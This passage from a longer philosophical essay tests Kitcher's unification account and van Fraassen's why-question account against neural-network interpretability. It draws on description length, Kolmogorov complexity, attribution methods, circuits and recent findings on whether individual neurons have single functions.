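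In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) grant that adding a description of a network to our beliefs can make those beliefs less unified. They reply that a derivation from a less unified set is still an explanation, though it may advance our understanding less than one from the best set, $E(K)$. They also argue that unification is a standard for theories, not single explanations, and that theories about AI already unify a good deal. For example, researchers use gradient descent, the standard training method, to analyse many different systems. The ResNet-18 architecture can both sort ordinary photographs into more than 1,000 categories and assess mammograms, and interpretability methods such as fitting a decision tree work on many networks.

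They also quote Kitcher's note about connectionist approaches and take it to hint at a role for networks in unification, but the role it suggests is as a model of a scientist's reasoning. Kitcher wanted a good way to represent what scientists do when they use the "same way of thinking again and again", and he thought something other than logic might represent it better. The note leaves open whether anyone can explain the network's own outputs. If someone developed Kitcher's suggestion, explanations might no longer have to be derivations, which would weaken the case for counting a long derivation from the weights as an explanation.

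### Second-best derivations

Kitcher's text counts against the answer that less unified derivations still explain. He writes that a derivation "must belong to the explanatory store" to be an acceptable ideal explanation. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) also reads him as holding that only the best explanation available at a given time is valid.

Kitcher needs this requirement. We can derive that a sample of salt dissolves from the fact that it was hexed, and we can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow. Each derivation belongs to some set of derivations that unifies our beliefs a little. If that were enough, both would be explanations, and Kitcher's theory would no longer solve the problems he designed it to solve.

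Erasmus and Brunet support their answer with Kitcher's remark that "in a certain sense, all explanation is deductive". They infer that derivations in a less unified set are DN explanations, and Prasetya has already conceded that complexity does not stop DN explanations from explaining. But the remark means that every explanation is a deduction, which does not imply that every deduction explains.

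Kitcher is less strict in places. He notes that people still explain things with Newton's mechanics and Mendel's rules, though these no longer agree with accepted beliefs, and he lets an everyday answer state only part of a derivation in the store. He also finds a derivation that calls salt "hexable", which all salt is, less bad than the one that calls the salt hexed. Erasmus and Brunet may well be right that a second-best derivation explains something, and critics of Kitcher's "winner-takes-all" theory would agree. But their claim is a reason to reject part of his theory, and a committed unificationist need not accept it.

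Kitcher does not treat complexity as a fault in itself either. Biologists who derive a trait from DNA sequences, instead of assuming which genes produce it, make the explanation longer but better, because a pattern that spells out intermediate steps is more stringent. He objects to unnecessary complexity, such as the word "hexable", and removes it with a rule for simplifying derivations. The indefeasibility thesis is therefore false on his theory, but showing that an explanation has many premises is not enough to refute the thesis.

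### Is a list of weights a law?

If unification only measures how good an explanation is, a separate criterion is needed for whether a derivation is an explanation. Erasmus and Brunet rely on the DN model for this. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez therefore calls their reply "parasitic" on the claim that DN explanations apply to neural networks, and he attacks that claim directly.

A DN explanation needs a law, and Hempel required laws to be general. He held that a finite list of facts about particular things only summarizes those facts. A list of every weight in a network ("this weight is 0.2, that one is −1.3", and so on) is such a list. Páez adds that a trained model serves one purpose and that its parameters depend on its training data, whereas a law should hold much more widely.

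Erasmus and Brunet could try moving the weights from the laws to the particular circumstances. The general premise would then be that any network with these connections and weights gives this output for this input. This premise is general, but it is a truth of arithmetic, not the law of nature that Hempel requires. Kitcher avoids this problem because he looks for generality in patterns instead of laws and applies his theory to mathematics too. The objection from laws therefore defeats the reply that Erasmus and Brunet gave, but not one based on patterns.

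Páez also complains that the four models explain only single events, so they cannot supply a global explanation of a whole network. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they did not know how to handle the explanation of laws, and Páez thinks things are no better today. But Kitcher meant his theory to cover the derivation of general facts, such as the derivation of Kepler's laws from Newton's. Páez sets unification aside to concentrate on the other four models, although unification is the model best able to answer this complaint.

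Another of his objections is that nobody can verify a network's weights, so nobody can know whether a list of them is true. As evidence, he cites a textbook passage by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville on whether models are *identifiable*. A model is identifiable if a large enough training set could rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and deep networks usually are not. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two hidden units, one that doubles its input and one that triples it. If we swap the two units, together with all their weights, the network's outputs stay the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two arrangements.

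But anyone who has the file can look up which arrangement the network uses. The passage concerns what we can infer about weights from data, and an engineer with the file does not need to infer them. Páez says later in the chapter that a trained model does not behave randomly, so the engineer can also check a derivation by rerunning the calculation. A customer who uses a model through a company's website cannot do this, but only because the company has kept the file private.

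*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 preprint, argues nearly the opposite, that we know how these systems work because people designed and built them. That is true of the arithmetic, but the designers still do not know what the trained weights represent.

Páez has a better argument that does not depend on access to the weights. In a linear system, doubling one input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so even a person who can see every weight may be unable to relate an output to features of the image. Erasmus and colleagues would call this a failure of understanding, not of explanation. Both sides accept that a person may know all the weights and still not understand the output. They disagree about whether the derivation of the output from those weights is an explanation.

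### One pattern and millions of weights

Prasetya also departs from Kitcher by counting premises rather than patterns. On Kitcher's count, an astronomer can use new masses for every planet without adding a pattern. Neither Prasetya nor his critics ask how many patterns one needs to derive a network's outputs, but the number seems to be small. The table shows a pattern for a one-layer network and two ways of filling it in, with invented numbers.

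| Step | Pattern | Breast image | Loan application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Premise | The input values are x₁ and x₂ | 3 and 1 | 2 and 4 |
| 2. Premise | Each class has weights w₁ and w₂ | Dense: 2 and −1; not dense: 1 and 1 | Grant: 3 and −1; refuse: 1 and 1 |
| 3. Premise | The score of a class is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | The same | The same |
| 4. From 1, 2 and 3 | The scores are s and t | Dense: 6 − 1 = 5; not dense: 3 + 1 = 4 | Grant: 6 − 4 = 2; refuse: 2 + 4 = 6 |
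| 5. Premise | The output is the class with the highest score | The same | The same |
| 6. From 4 and 5 | The output is C | Dense | Refuse |

A deeper network repeats the calculation for each layer and applies a simple function to the sums between layers. Since derivations that share a pattern must have the same number of steps, networks with different numbers of layers may need different patterns. But a network with a million weights in a layer needs no more patterns than one with ten.

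Putting all the weights into one premise is not gerrymandering either, at least by Kitcher's own practice. One premise of his Mendelian pattern lists the genotype of every individual in a family tree, however many there are. His ban on patchwork predicates does not apply, because "has a weight of" means the same thing for every connection in a network.

Even if we count premises, we have to compare them with the number of conclusions. An image of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), and a network's weights determine an output for each one. The conclusions are all of one kind, as Prasetya points out, but they vastly outnumber the premises.

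A more serious worry is that the pattern in the table fits too many possible outputs. If we change the weights for "dense" from 2 and −1 to 1 and −1, the score for "dense" falls from 5 to 2 and the same image comes out as "not dense". The pattern alone rules out neither output, so the output depends on the numbers that fill it. Newton's mechanics would have a similar weakness if physicists could choose any force they liked for each planet, but the law of gravitation fixes the force from masses and distances.

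The pattern isn't empty, because a derivation is acceptable only if we accept its premises, and we can read the weights from a file without first knowing the output. This is an advantage over explaining events by God's wishes, which we would have to guess. We could also make the pattern more stringent by fixing the weights, so that only the input varies, but then it would cover only one network. Kitcher gives no rule for weighing stringency against range.

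Gradient descent supplies some of what the pattern lacks, because it determines the weights. At each step, the training program calculates how fast the network's error would rise if a given weight increased. This rate is the gradient, $g$. The program then changes the weight according to the rule

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta g$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 2, its gradient is 3 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Given the starting weights, the training images, the order in which the program used them and the other settings, we could in principle derive the final weights by repeating this rule. That appears to satisfy Prasetya's exception for weights that follow from a smaller set of principles. The derivation still needs tens of thousands of mammograms as premises, but on Kitcher's account these fill in a pattern,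 just as the masses of the planets do.

Neural networks fare well under a literal reading of Kitcher's criteria. One pattern derives the weights from the training process, another derives the outputs from the weights, and both apply to many models. But a doctor who had both derivations might still not know whether the classifier responds to breast tissue or to a label the hospital printed in the corner of the image. The derivations repeat the same steps in every case, but they do not show what the cases have in common that matters to the doctor.

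### A theory of breast tissue or a thing to be explained

Prasetya concludes both that the classifier cannot "give us unifying explanations" and that neural networks are not explainable, but these are different claims. The first treats the network as a theory that might explain something else, and the second treats it as the thing to be explained. A narrow range is a fault in a theory, but it does not make a thing hard to explain. Sickle-cell anaemia is a single disease, and biologists explain it with a pattern that also covers traits in peas. Similarly, the outputs of a network that only classifies mammograms could fit a pattern that covers thousands of other networks.

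Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher wanted to explain why the network put a given image in a given class, so for them the explanandum is the network's behaviour. Prasetya's point about range bears instead on whether the network could help to explain breast density, which is part of a separate debate about whether models explain the world. Beisbart (2025) takes up that debate in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* and asks under what conditions deep networks give people explanatory understanding of real-world phenomena.

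As a theory of breast tissue, the classifier does fail Kitcher's test, mainly because of the direction of its reasoning rather than the number of its weights. A mammogram is in effect a shadow that the breast casts on an X-ray detector. A network that works out the density of the tissue from the image is reasoning from a shadow to the object that cast it, as when a flagpole's height is derived from the length of its shadow. An explanation of why the tissue is dense would have to describe how it developed. A linear model with three weights would have the same defect if it worked from the same images.

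### What AI research unifies

Of the three kinds of unification that Erasmus and Brunet find in AI research, gradient descent has the best claim to be an argument pattern, though it derives a network's weights. A shared architecture unifies less. ResNet-18 can classify both photographs and mammograms, but only after training has given it suitable weights, and the two trained networks share mostly the form of the calculation. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Engineers use transformers for many different tasks, and the models may become explainable one day, but their shared architecture doesn't guarantee it.

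Interpretability methods come closest to what the doctor needs, since they try to relate outputs to features that people recognise. But the same method can produce very different results on different networks. A researcher can fit decision trees to a hundred networks in the same way and get a hundred unrelated trees. A tree's rules must also be true of the network to serve as premises, but Páez, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, holds that a surrogate model never matches the original perfectly.

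Kitcher's theory also makes it hard to justify adding a pattern based on visible features. The network's arithmetic already yields every output, so the added pattern gives no new conclusions about what the network outputs. Kitcher rejected the shadow pattern for the same reason. He might answer with his example of the ratio of boys to girls at birth, where natural selection explains more than a full causal history because it accounts for the ratio in any large human population. An account of visible features could have a similar advantage if it held for many classifiers with different weights. Neither side presents evidence that any current method has produced such an account.

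## Measuring how far an explanation method unifies

Kitcher's criteria have no units, so it is hard to compare how much two explanations of a network unify. Interpretability researchers have begun to judge their methods by description length in bits, which is a candidate measure of unification. They also use "unify" in a sense that has little to do with Kitcher's.

### Unifying methods and unifying behaviour

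Lundberg and Lee called their 2017 paper on SHAP "a unified approach" because it brought six existing attribution methods, including LIME, under one formula. All six describe an output as a baseline plus a number for each feature. Zhong's (2026) General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE) covers many more kinds of method. It represents attributions, surrogates, counterfactuals and several other kinds of explanation as combinations of five operations: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, an optional further analysis, and putting the results together. Its users can trace each claim in an explanation back to the evidence for it. Zhong grants that fitting a method into the framework does not show that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them.

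Both papers unify explanation methods. Kitcher could approve if we wanted to explain the methods themselves, since one formula lets us derive the properties that six of them share. But a bank that wants to know why its credit model refuses people needs to explain the model's outputs, and a single attribution formula can still return an unrelated list of numbers for each applicant. By Kitcher's standard, an explanation method unifies those outputs to the extent that it lets us derive many of them from few patterns.

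### Counting bits

Kitcher gave no rule for weighing the number of patterns against the number of conclusions. Statisticians and computer scientists face a similar choice when they fit a model to data, and many of them settle it by the principle of *minimum description length* (MDL). They choose the explanation $E$ of some data $D$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(E) + L(D \mid E)$$

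Here $L(E)$ is the length of the explanation in bits, and $L(D \mid E)$ is the number of bits we must add to recover the data exactly. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose a credit model has processed 1,000 applications, and we explain each result with its own 20-bit statement, for a total of 20,000 bits. Now suppose a 200-bit rule gives the right result for 950 of them. Each of the 50 exceptions takes another 30 bits, 10 to identify the application among the 1,000 (since 2¹⁰ = 1,024) and 20 to state its result. The rule and its exceptions together take 200 + 50 × 30 = 1,700 bits, less than a tenth of the original total.

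A rule can save bits and still explain the model poorly. With 600 exceptions, the total would be 18,200 bits, which is still fewer than the list needs, but the rule would fail in 60% of cases.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to neural networks in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Their data are the model's behaviour, so the second term becomes the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model. A scientist with noisy measurements has to trade the two terms against each other, but interpretability researchers have the exact function, so they can fix a tolerable error and look for the shortest explanation within it. In the credit example, the 200-bit rule is enough on its own at a tolerance of 5%. A tolerance of 1% allows only ten errors, so the explanation must include 40 of the exceptions and grows to 1,400 bits.

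This measure handles one of the problems that troubled Kitcher, that every fact can be derived from itself. Such derivations save no length, because the premises are as long as the conclusions. Schurz and Lambert's scoring also handles this problem, and an exception in this measure plays the same role as a basic belief in theirs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why we might expect networks to have short explanations. A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions, but nothing shorter can replace a table of random numbers. They also point out that compressing a document into a zip file does not obviously help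 anyone understand it, and conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. That seems right, but we cannot identify those compressions by counting bits.

### What the number of bits leaves out

Compression captures part of what Kitcher meant by stringency. If we explain events by God's wishes, we need a separate guess for every event, each of which adds bits. But Kitcher also counted a pattern as more stringent if it spells out intermediate steps, and compression works against this. Suppose our 200-bit rule goes straight from income and debts to the result, although the model first estimates the risk of default. Including that step might add 60 bits without correcting any outputs, so the shortest explanation omits it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component it covers does. Without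 this requirement, one could truthfully describe every component as "a mathematical function".

An explanation's length also depends on the language it is written in. If the bank's staff have a name, "type 7", for the applicants whom the rule refuses, they can state the rule in 10 bits, but a newcomer needs the other 190 to learn what the name means. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A theorem from the 1960s shows that changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which is the same for every function. A constant of 10,000 bits hardly matters for a network with a million 16-bit weights, or 16 million bits, but it can reverse the ranking of explanations short enough to read. For example, lengths of 1,700 and 20,000 bits could become 11,700 and 10,000. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity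 is partly subjective and varies with the interpreter's goals and abilities. Kitcher had a similar difficulty, since his ban on patchwork predicates depends on which predicates a community finds natural.

For neural networks, choosing a language largely means choosing the parts to describe. Many researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-describes the first one's activations (the numbers its units pass on) as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features". The experimenter chooses the dictionary's size, and a single feature in a smaller dictionary often splits into several finer ones in a larger dictionary. Many in the field treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the network's true features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is one true decomposition. Biologists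 choose whether to study ecosystems, organisms, cells or molecules according to what they want to know, without asking which level is correct. If networks are like this, we can compare description lengths only after choosing a level, and a network may have several good explanatory stores instead of the single best one Kitcher hoped for.

Even when researchers agree on the parts, they may be seeking a short description of the wrong thing. Sparse autoencoders give short descriptions of activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method for finding short descriptions of the parameters that make a causal difference each time the network runs. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, and the paper calls its measure "merely a proxy" for that. Nobody yet has a general way to measure how simple a component's computation is.

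### Unification among the explanatory virtues

In 2023 and 2024 two teams explained how the same network performed the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, yet they described incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), respond to such cases with a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take the list from Bayesian probability, from Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, from the physicist David Deutsch and from Hempel. It includes accuracy, simplicity, falsifiability and unification, for which they give a formula:

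$$\text{Unif}(E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\times\dots\times P(x_n \mid E)}\right]$$

The formula compares how well $E$ predicts the observations as a set with how well it predicts them one at a time, averaged over the observations we would expect if $E$ were true. For example, $E$ might imply only that the model treats two loan applicants alike, with refusal and approval equally likely. Each applicant then has a ½ chance of refusal, so if the two results were independent, the chance of two refusals would be ½ × ½ = ¼. Under $E$ it is ½. The ratio is 2 for two refusals and for two approvals, which gives a score of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An explanation with a separate, unconnected rule for each applicant scores 0.

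This formula differs from Kitcher's idea of unification. An explanation that determines every output gives each one a probability of 1 and all of them together a probability of 1, so it scores log 1 = 0 however few patterns it uses. Newton's derivation of the planets' orbits from known masses and positions would also score 0. The formula is useful for measuring how closely an incomplete explanation connects the observations, but description length is closer to Kitcher's idea.

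Deutsch holds that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that one cannot easily adjust it to fit whatever turns up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define such an explanation as a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity. When both are measured in bits, this quantity is the negative of the total description length, so an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit would shorten the total. Adding a 40-bit clause to the credit rule to remove one 30-bit exception makes the total 10 bits longer, so we can dismiss the clause as ad hoc. If the clause removed five such exceptions, it would be worth adding because it would shorten the total by 110 bits.

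Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate several kinds of mechanistic explanation, and they score both circuits and sparse autoencoders poorly on unification. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, and an explanation of two related tasks gets no extra credit for using the same components in both. Sparse autoencoders do a little better because a single dictionary must represent every activation in a layer, but experimenters can keep enlarging the dictionary without much justification. Listing a model's features may be like naming all the beetles in a forest without learning how they evolved or how they interact. The scores are the two researchers' judgements based on a rubric, and nobody has yet replaced them with measurements.

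The *compact proofs* method comes closest to measuring unification. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof of a lower bound on the model's accuracy, then check how short the proof is and how close the bound is to the true accuracy. In small models, more faithful explanations gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds. As of 2025, nobody knew how to get informative results for much larger models.

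People who write explanations of nature seem to unify without being told to. In *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, Valentino and Freitas studied collections of written scientific explanations that researchers use to build and test AI models. They found that the distribution of central sentences across explanations is connected to the sentences' unifying power, the range of facts they help to explain. To invent an example, "friction produces heat" could help to explain both why rubbing your hands warms them and why a car's brakes get hot. Other sentences, such as "rubbing is a kind of friction", must connect it to each case, and the collections contain many definitions and classifications that do this. Most of the explanations also mention causes or mechanisms. Valentino and Freitas conclude that the main function of an explanation is to unify, but that it must also cite causes.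 Their evidence concerns what people write about the natural world, where unifying regularities are already known, so it doesn't show whether a neural network has such regularities to find.

### Explanations simpler than the model

There is also a limit on how far compression can go. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that imitates it. Writing $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity, Rao proves that if

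$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then $g$ and $f$ give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is short. If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, the program for $g$ would also compute $f$. Then $f$ would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible. In the credit example, if 1,700 bits really is the shortest exact description of the thousand results, a 200-bit rule has to get some of them wrong.

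The theorem is sound, but it still allows a large network to have a short, exact explanation, because $K(f)$ measures the complexity of the function, and the file that holds the network may be far larger. For example, a one-line explanation can match a network with a million weights on every input if the network has learned to add two numbers. No general procedure can calculate $K$, so for a real network we usually cannot tell how much shorter than the network an exact explanation could be.

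The input on which the explanation must disagree with the model may also never occur. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary on Rao's paper, imagines a model of retinal scans that is complicated only for physically impossible combinations of measurements. A simple explanation could then match the model on every scan a clinic sees, at least until a new kind of patient or camera produces different inputs. In this case, the average error over the inputs in use would be zero, although Rao also claims it must be above zero.

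The theorem also assumes that an explanation gives an output for every input. The statement "The model refuses everyone who earns under £20,000" does not meet this assumption, because it gives no output for other applicants. It can be true without exception and still be far shorter than any description of the whole model. The same is true of a counterfactual about one applicant's income. Rao's result seriously constrains global surrogates, which have to imitate the model on every input, but many explanations are not meant to do that.

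### Attributions and surrogate trees

Feature attributions unify poorly. In the earlier SHAP example, we can derive the applicant's score from the average and the shares of income and debts, as 60 − 17.5 − 22.5 = 20. But the program needed the score of 20 to work out those two shares, so this comes close to deriving a fact from itself. Attributions can also take more bits than the decisions they explain. If a model uses ten features and each gets an 8-bit number, explaining one refusal takes 80 bits, while recording the refusal takes one. For 1,000 applicants, that is 80,000 bits of explanation for 1,000 bits of decisions.

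LIME does somewhat better because its weighted sum also predicts the outputs for similar inputs. Attributions can also lead someone to a unifying rule. For example, a reader of LIME's output might suspect that the word "Posting" makes the classifier more likely to choose "Atheism", a rule that would account for many classifications. But the reader has to make that generalisation and check it on other messages, because LIME explained only one.

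A surrogate tree compresses a model's outputs much better, provided it stays small. Rao estimates that a tree with $n$ nodes takes on the order of $n \log n$ bits. For 10,000 nodes that is roughly 130,000 bits, which is too many to compress the outputs for a thousand applications but compresses those for ten million very well. A tree will usually get some cases wrong, but it can still supply true premises if we list the exceptions, as in "the model follows this rule except in these 50 cases." However, we can list exceptions only among cases we have checked. For the next applicant, we have only the rule and an estimate of how often it fails.

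A decision tree can also match every output of a network without describing any of the steps by which the network reached it. Gauderis and colleagues call a match in outputs *behavioural faithfulness* and a match in the steps *explanatory faithfulness*. A tree with few exceptions unifies what the network does well, but explaining how the network does it requires patterns found inside the network.

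### Recurring circuits

The hope that such patterns exist goes back at least to *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, a 2020 article on image models by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues. They proposed that networks contain features people can understand, that the weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. For instance, image networks often recognise dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, then combine the two to recognise a dog facing either way.

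The *induction head*, a component of language models, fits Kitcher's idea of an argument pattern rather well. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. As a template: the text contains A followed by B; the current word is A; therefore the head raises the probability of B. If a story mentions "Doctor Okafor" and later repeats "Doctor", the head raises the probability of "Okafor". The same template covers a repeated line of a song or a variable name in a program. *Evaluating Explanations* cites induction heads as evidence that a single mechanism can help explain many tasks, though attempts to find the same circuits across many models have had mixed results.

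### Does a neuron have one job?

To build more templates like this, researchers need parts that they can describe briefly. For years they doubted that single neurons could be described this way, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, the best available description of that neuron is "responds to cats or cars", which is the sort of patchwork predicate that Kitcher ruled out. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to separate the concepts that share neurons.

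Several findings from 2026 have revived interest in neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits traced through neurons are about as sparse as those traced through the features of a sparse autoencoder. This favours neurons when explanations are compared by length, because an explanation that uses an autoencoder's features must also include its dictionary, while the neurons are already part of the model.

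In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) On this view, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share (*Media Monitor* 2026, summarizing an *MIT Technology Review* article), and "responds to this V shape" is a good predicate.

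Other cases are less clear. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one function with offshoots. By Kitcher's test, it counts as one if knowing the earlier stages gives us reason to expect the later ones. The step from "diy" to "do it yourself" passes easily, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted "do it yourself" from "iy" alone. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation is included, and warns against relying much on the exact number.

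*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap 2026, published by Anthropic) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospel of John. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both. So a neuron that needs two descriptions on the input side may need only one on the output side. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would let one dictionary serve for most of the network.

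If these results hold up and nearly every neuron has a short, accurate label, a list of the labels would be much shorter than a list of the weights. A neuron with 10,000 16-bit weights takes 160,000 bits to specify, while a one-sentence label might take 200. But a million labelled neurons would still be a million separate entries, much like the list of beetles. Kitcher's kind of unification would also require the neurons to work together in a limited number of recurring ways.

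In the largest models, so many neurons work together that an explanation in terms of individual neurons may be very long. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off all but the most active neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). In the parts of the model they tested, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. An explanation that mentions each of them would therefore be about twenty times as long, unless someone finds a way to group them.

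Other researchers doubt that the problem has become easier. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the main groups that aimed at a complete account, has changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on decomposing models into parts and describing how they interact. It now gives more attention to work that could help with safety within about eighteen months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

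### Theories of training

Theories of how training works cover a much wider range of cases than any circuit does. Gradient descent provides one pattern for deriving the weights of very different networks, but it doesn't explain why networks with far more weights than they seem to need do well on new data instead of just memorising the old. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question through description length, using *prequential regret*, which roughly measures how much worse a network predicts its training examples when they first appear in training than after training. Developers can calculate it from the record of training, without setting aside test data.

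Yang and colleagues prove that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, its regret is on average at least as large as the description length of its trained weights, in a code suited to the training procedure. They also prove that a short description length for such a network limits, with high probability, its error on new data. A network that learns with little regret therefore has weights with a short description, and we can expect it to generalise.

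This pattern is attractive by Kitcher's criteria because the same derivation could apply to a classifier of mammograms, a credit model and a language model, with different numbers in the blanks. But its conclusion is a limit on how often a network makes mistakes, and no individual output follows from it. The theorem would apply equally to two credit models with the same regret, even if they refused entirely different people.

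## Van Fraassen's account of explanations as answers to why-questions

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. He rejects the assumption that an explanation is an argument, which Hempel and Kitcher share even though they disagree about which arguments explain. On his account, the same information can explain in one conversation and merely describe in another. A report on oil producers and their output describes the oil supply if someone asked about the supply, and explains the price of oil if someone asked why it rose. He compares "explanation" with "daughter". Every woman is a daughter, but calling her one relates her to a parent, just as calling a statement an explanation relates it to a question.

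### One sentence, several questions

The words of a why-question often leave open what the speaker wants to know. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than Eve ate the apple, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the third question but a poor answer to the second, since another fruit would also have satisfied his hunger. Van Fraassen credits the point to unpublished work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974.

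The intended alternatives can even decide whether a question has an answer. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and few of them do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers do not, a doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis. If someone at the son's country club asks why he has it and the other members do not, and every member has had untreated syphilis, the doctor's answer is still true but does not distinguish him from the others. Hempel's account has trouble even with the mother's question, because it requires the explanans to make the event probable, and untreated syphilis does not make paresis probable.

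Van Fraassen represents a why-question as three things taken together:

$$Q = \langle P, X, R \rangle$$

The topic $P$ is the statement the questioner wants explained. The contrast class $X$ is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation $R$ is the condition a proposition must meet to count as a reason of the kind asked for.

His main example is a metal conductor that warps when a short circuit in a power station sends a million amps through it. The topic is that this conductor is warped. The contrast class might be this conductor warping and another one warping, or this conductor warping and keeping its shape. An engineer who asks what events led up to the warping will accept an answer about a closed switch or moisture in the switch. If she already knows about the switch, she may want to know what standing condition allowed a current to bend metal, and the answer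 is the earth's magnetic field. The field's vertical component at that spot is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ tesla and the conductor is 2 metres long, so the force is 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 2 × 10⁶ = 100 newtons. The conductor weighs half a kilogram, so this force is enough to accelerate it at 200 m/s², about twenty times the acceleration due to gravity. A visitor who wrongly supposes that the bend has a purpose might ask what it is for. The engineer and the visitor can ask all three questions in the same words.

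A person's job often determines which relevance relation they have in mind. In an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. All four may be right, but van Fraassen points out that their answers do not add up to a longer one. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and considers what would have happened with a clear view, while the carriage-builder does the reverse.

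### Direct answers, and questions to reject

A direct answer has the form "$P$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$", and van Fraassen calls $A$ its core. It counts as a direct answer only if $A$ bears the relation $R$ to the topic and contrast class. The answer is true if $P$ is true, every other member of $X$ is false, and $A$ is true. In his view, the word "because" signals only that $A$ is a reason of the kind requested. If someone asks him why he got up at seven and wants to know what led up to it, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If they want his motive, he will say that he had no particular reason, even though the clatter did wake him.

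It follows that a why-question presupposes three things:

- the topic is true
- no other member of the contrast class is true
- at least one true proposition bears the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class

The first two presuppositions make up the *central presupposition*. People often ask why something happened without knowing whether there is a reason, so van Fraassen does not require them to know that all three hold. He says that a question *arises* in a context if the background knowledge $K$ (the theories and facts accepted there) implies the central presupposition and does not imply that any presupposition is false.

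If a question does not arise, the proper response is to correct it. Wesley Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, gives the example "Why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?" Nobody had established that Hoffa, a union leader who disappeared, was murdered, so $K$ does not imply the topic. The question "Why did this unstable nucleus decay at this moment?" also does not arise, but for a different reason. The nucleus did decay then, but according to physics nothing made it decay at that moment rather than another.

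Van Fraassen also says that the question at the country club has no answer. By his own definition, the question does not arise if medicine implies that nothing distinguishes the members who develop paresis from the rest, but it does arise if doctors have not found the difference yet. In that case, they should say that they don't know. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) draws attention to this middle position, in which a question arises but current science cannot answer it.

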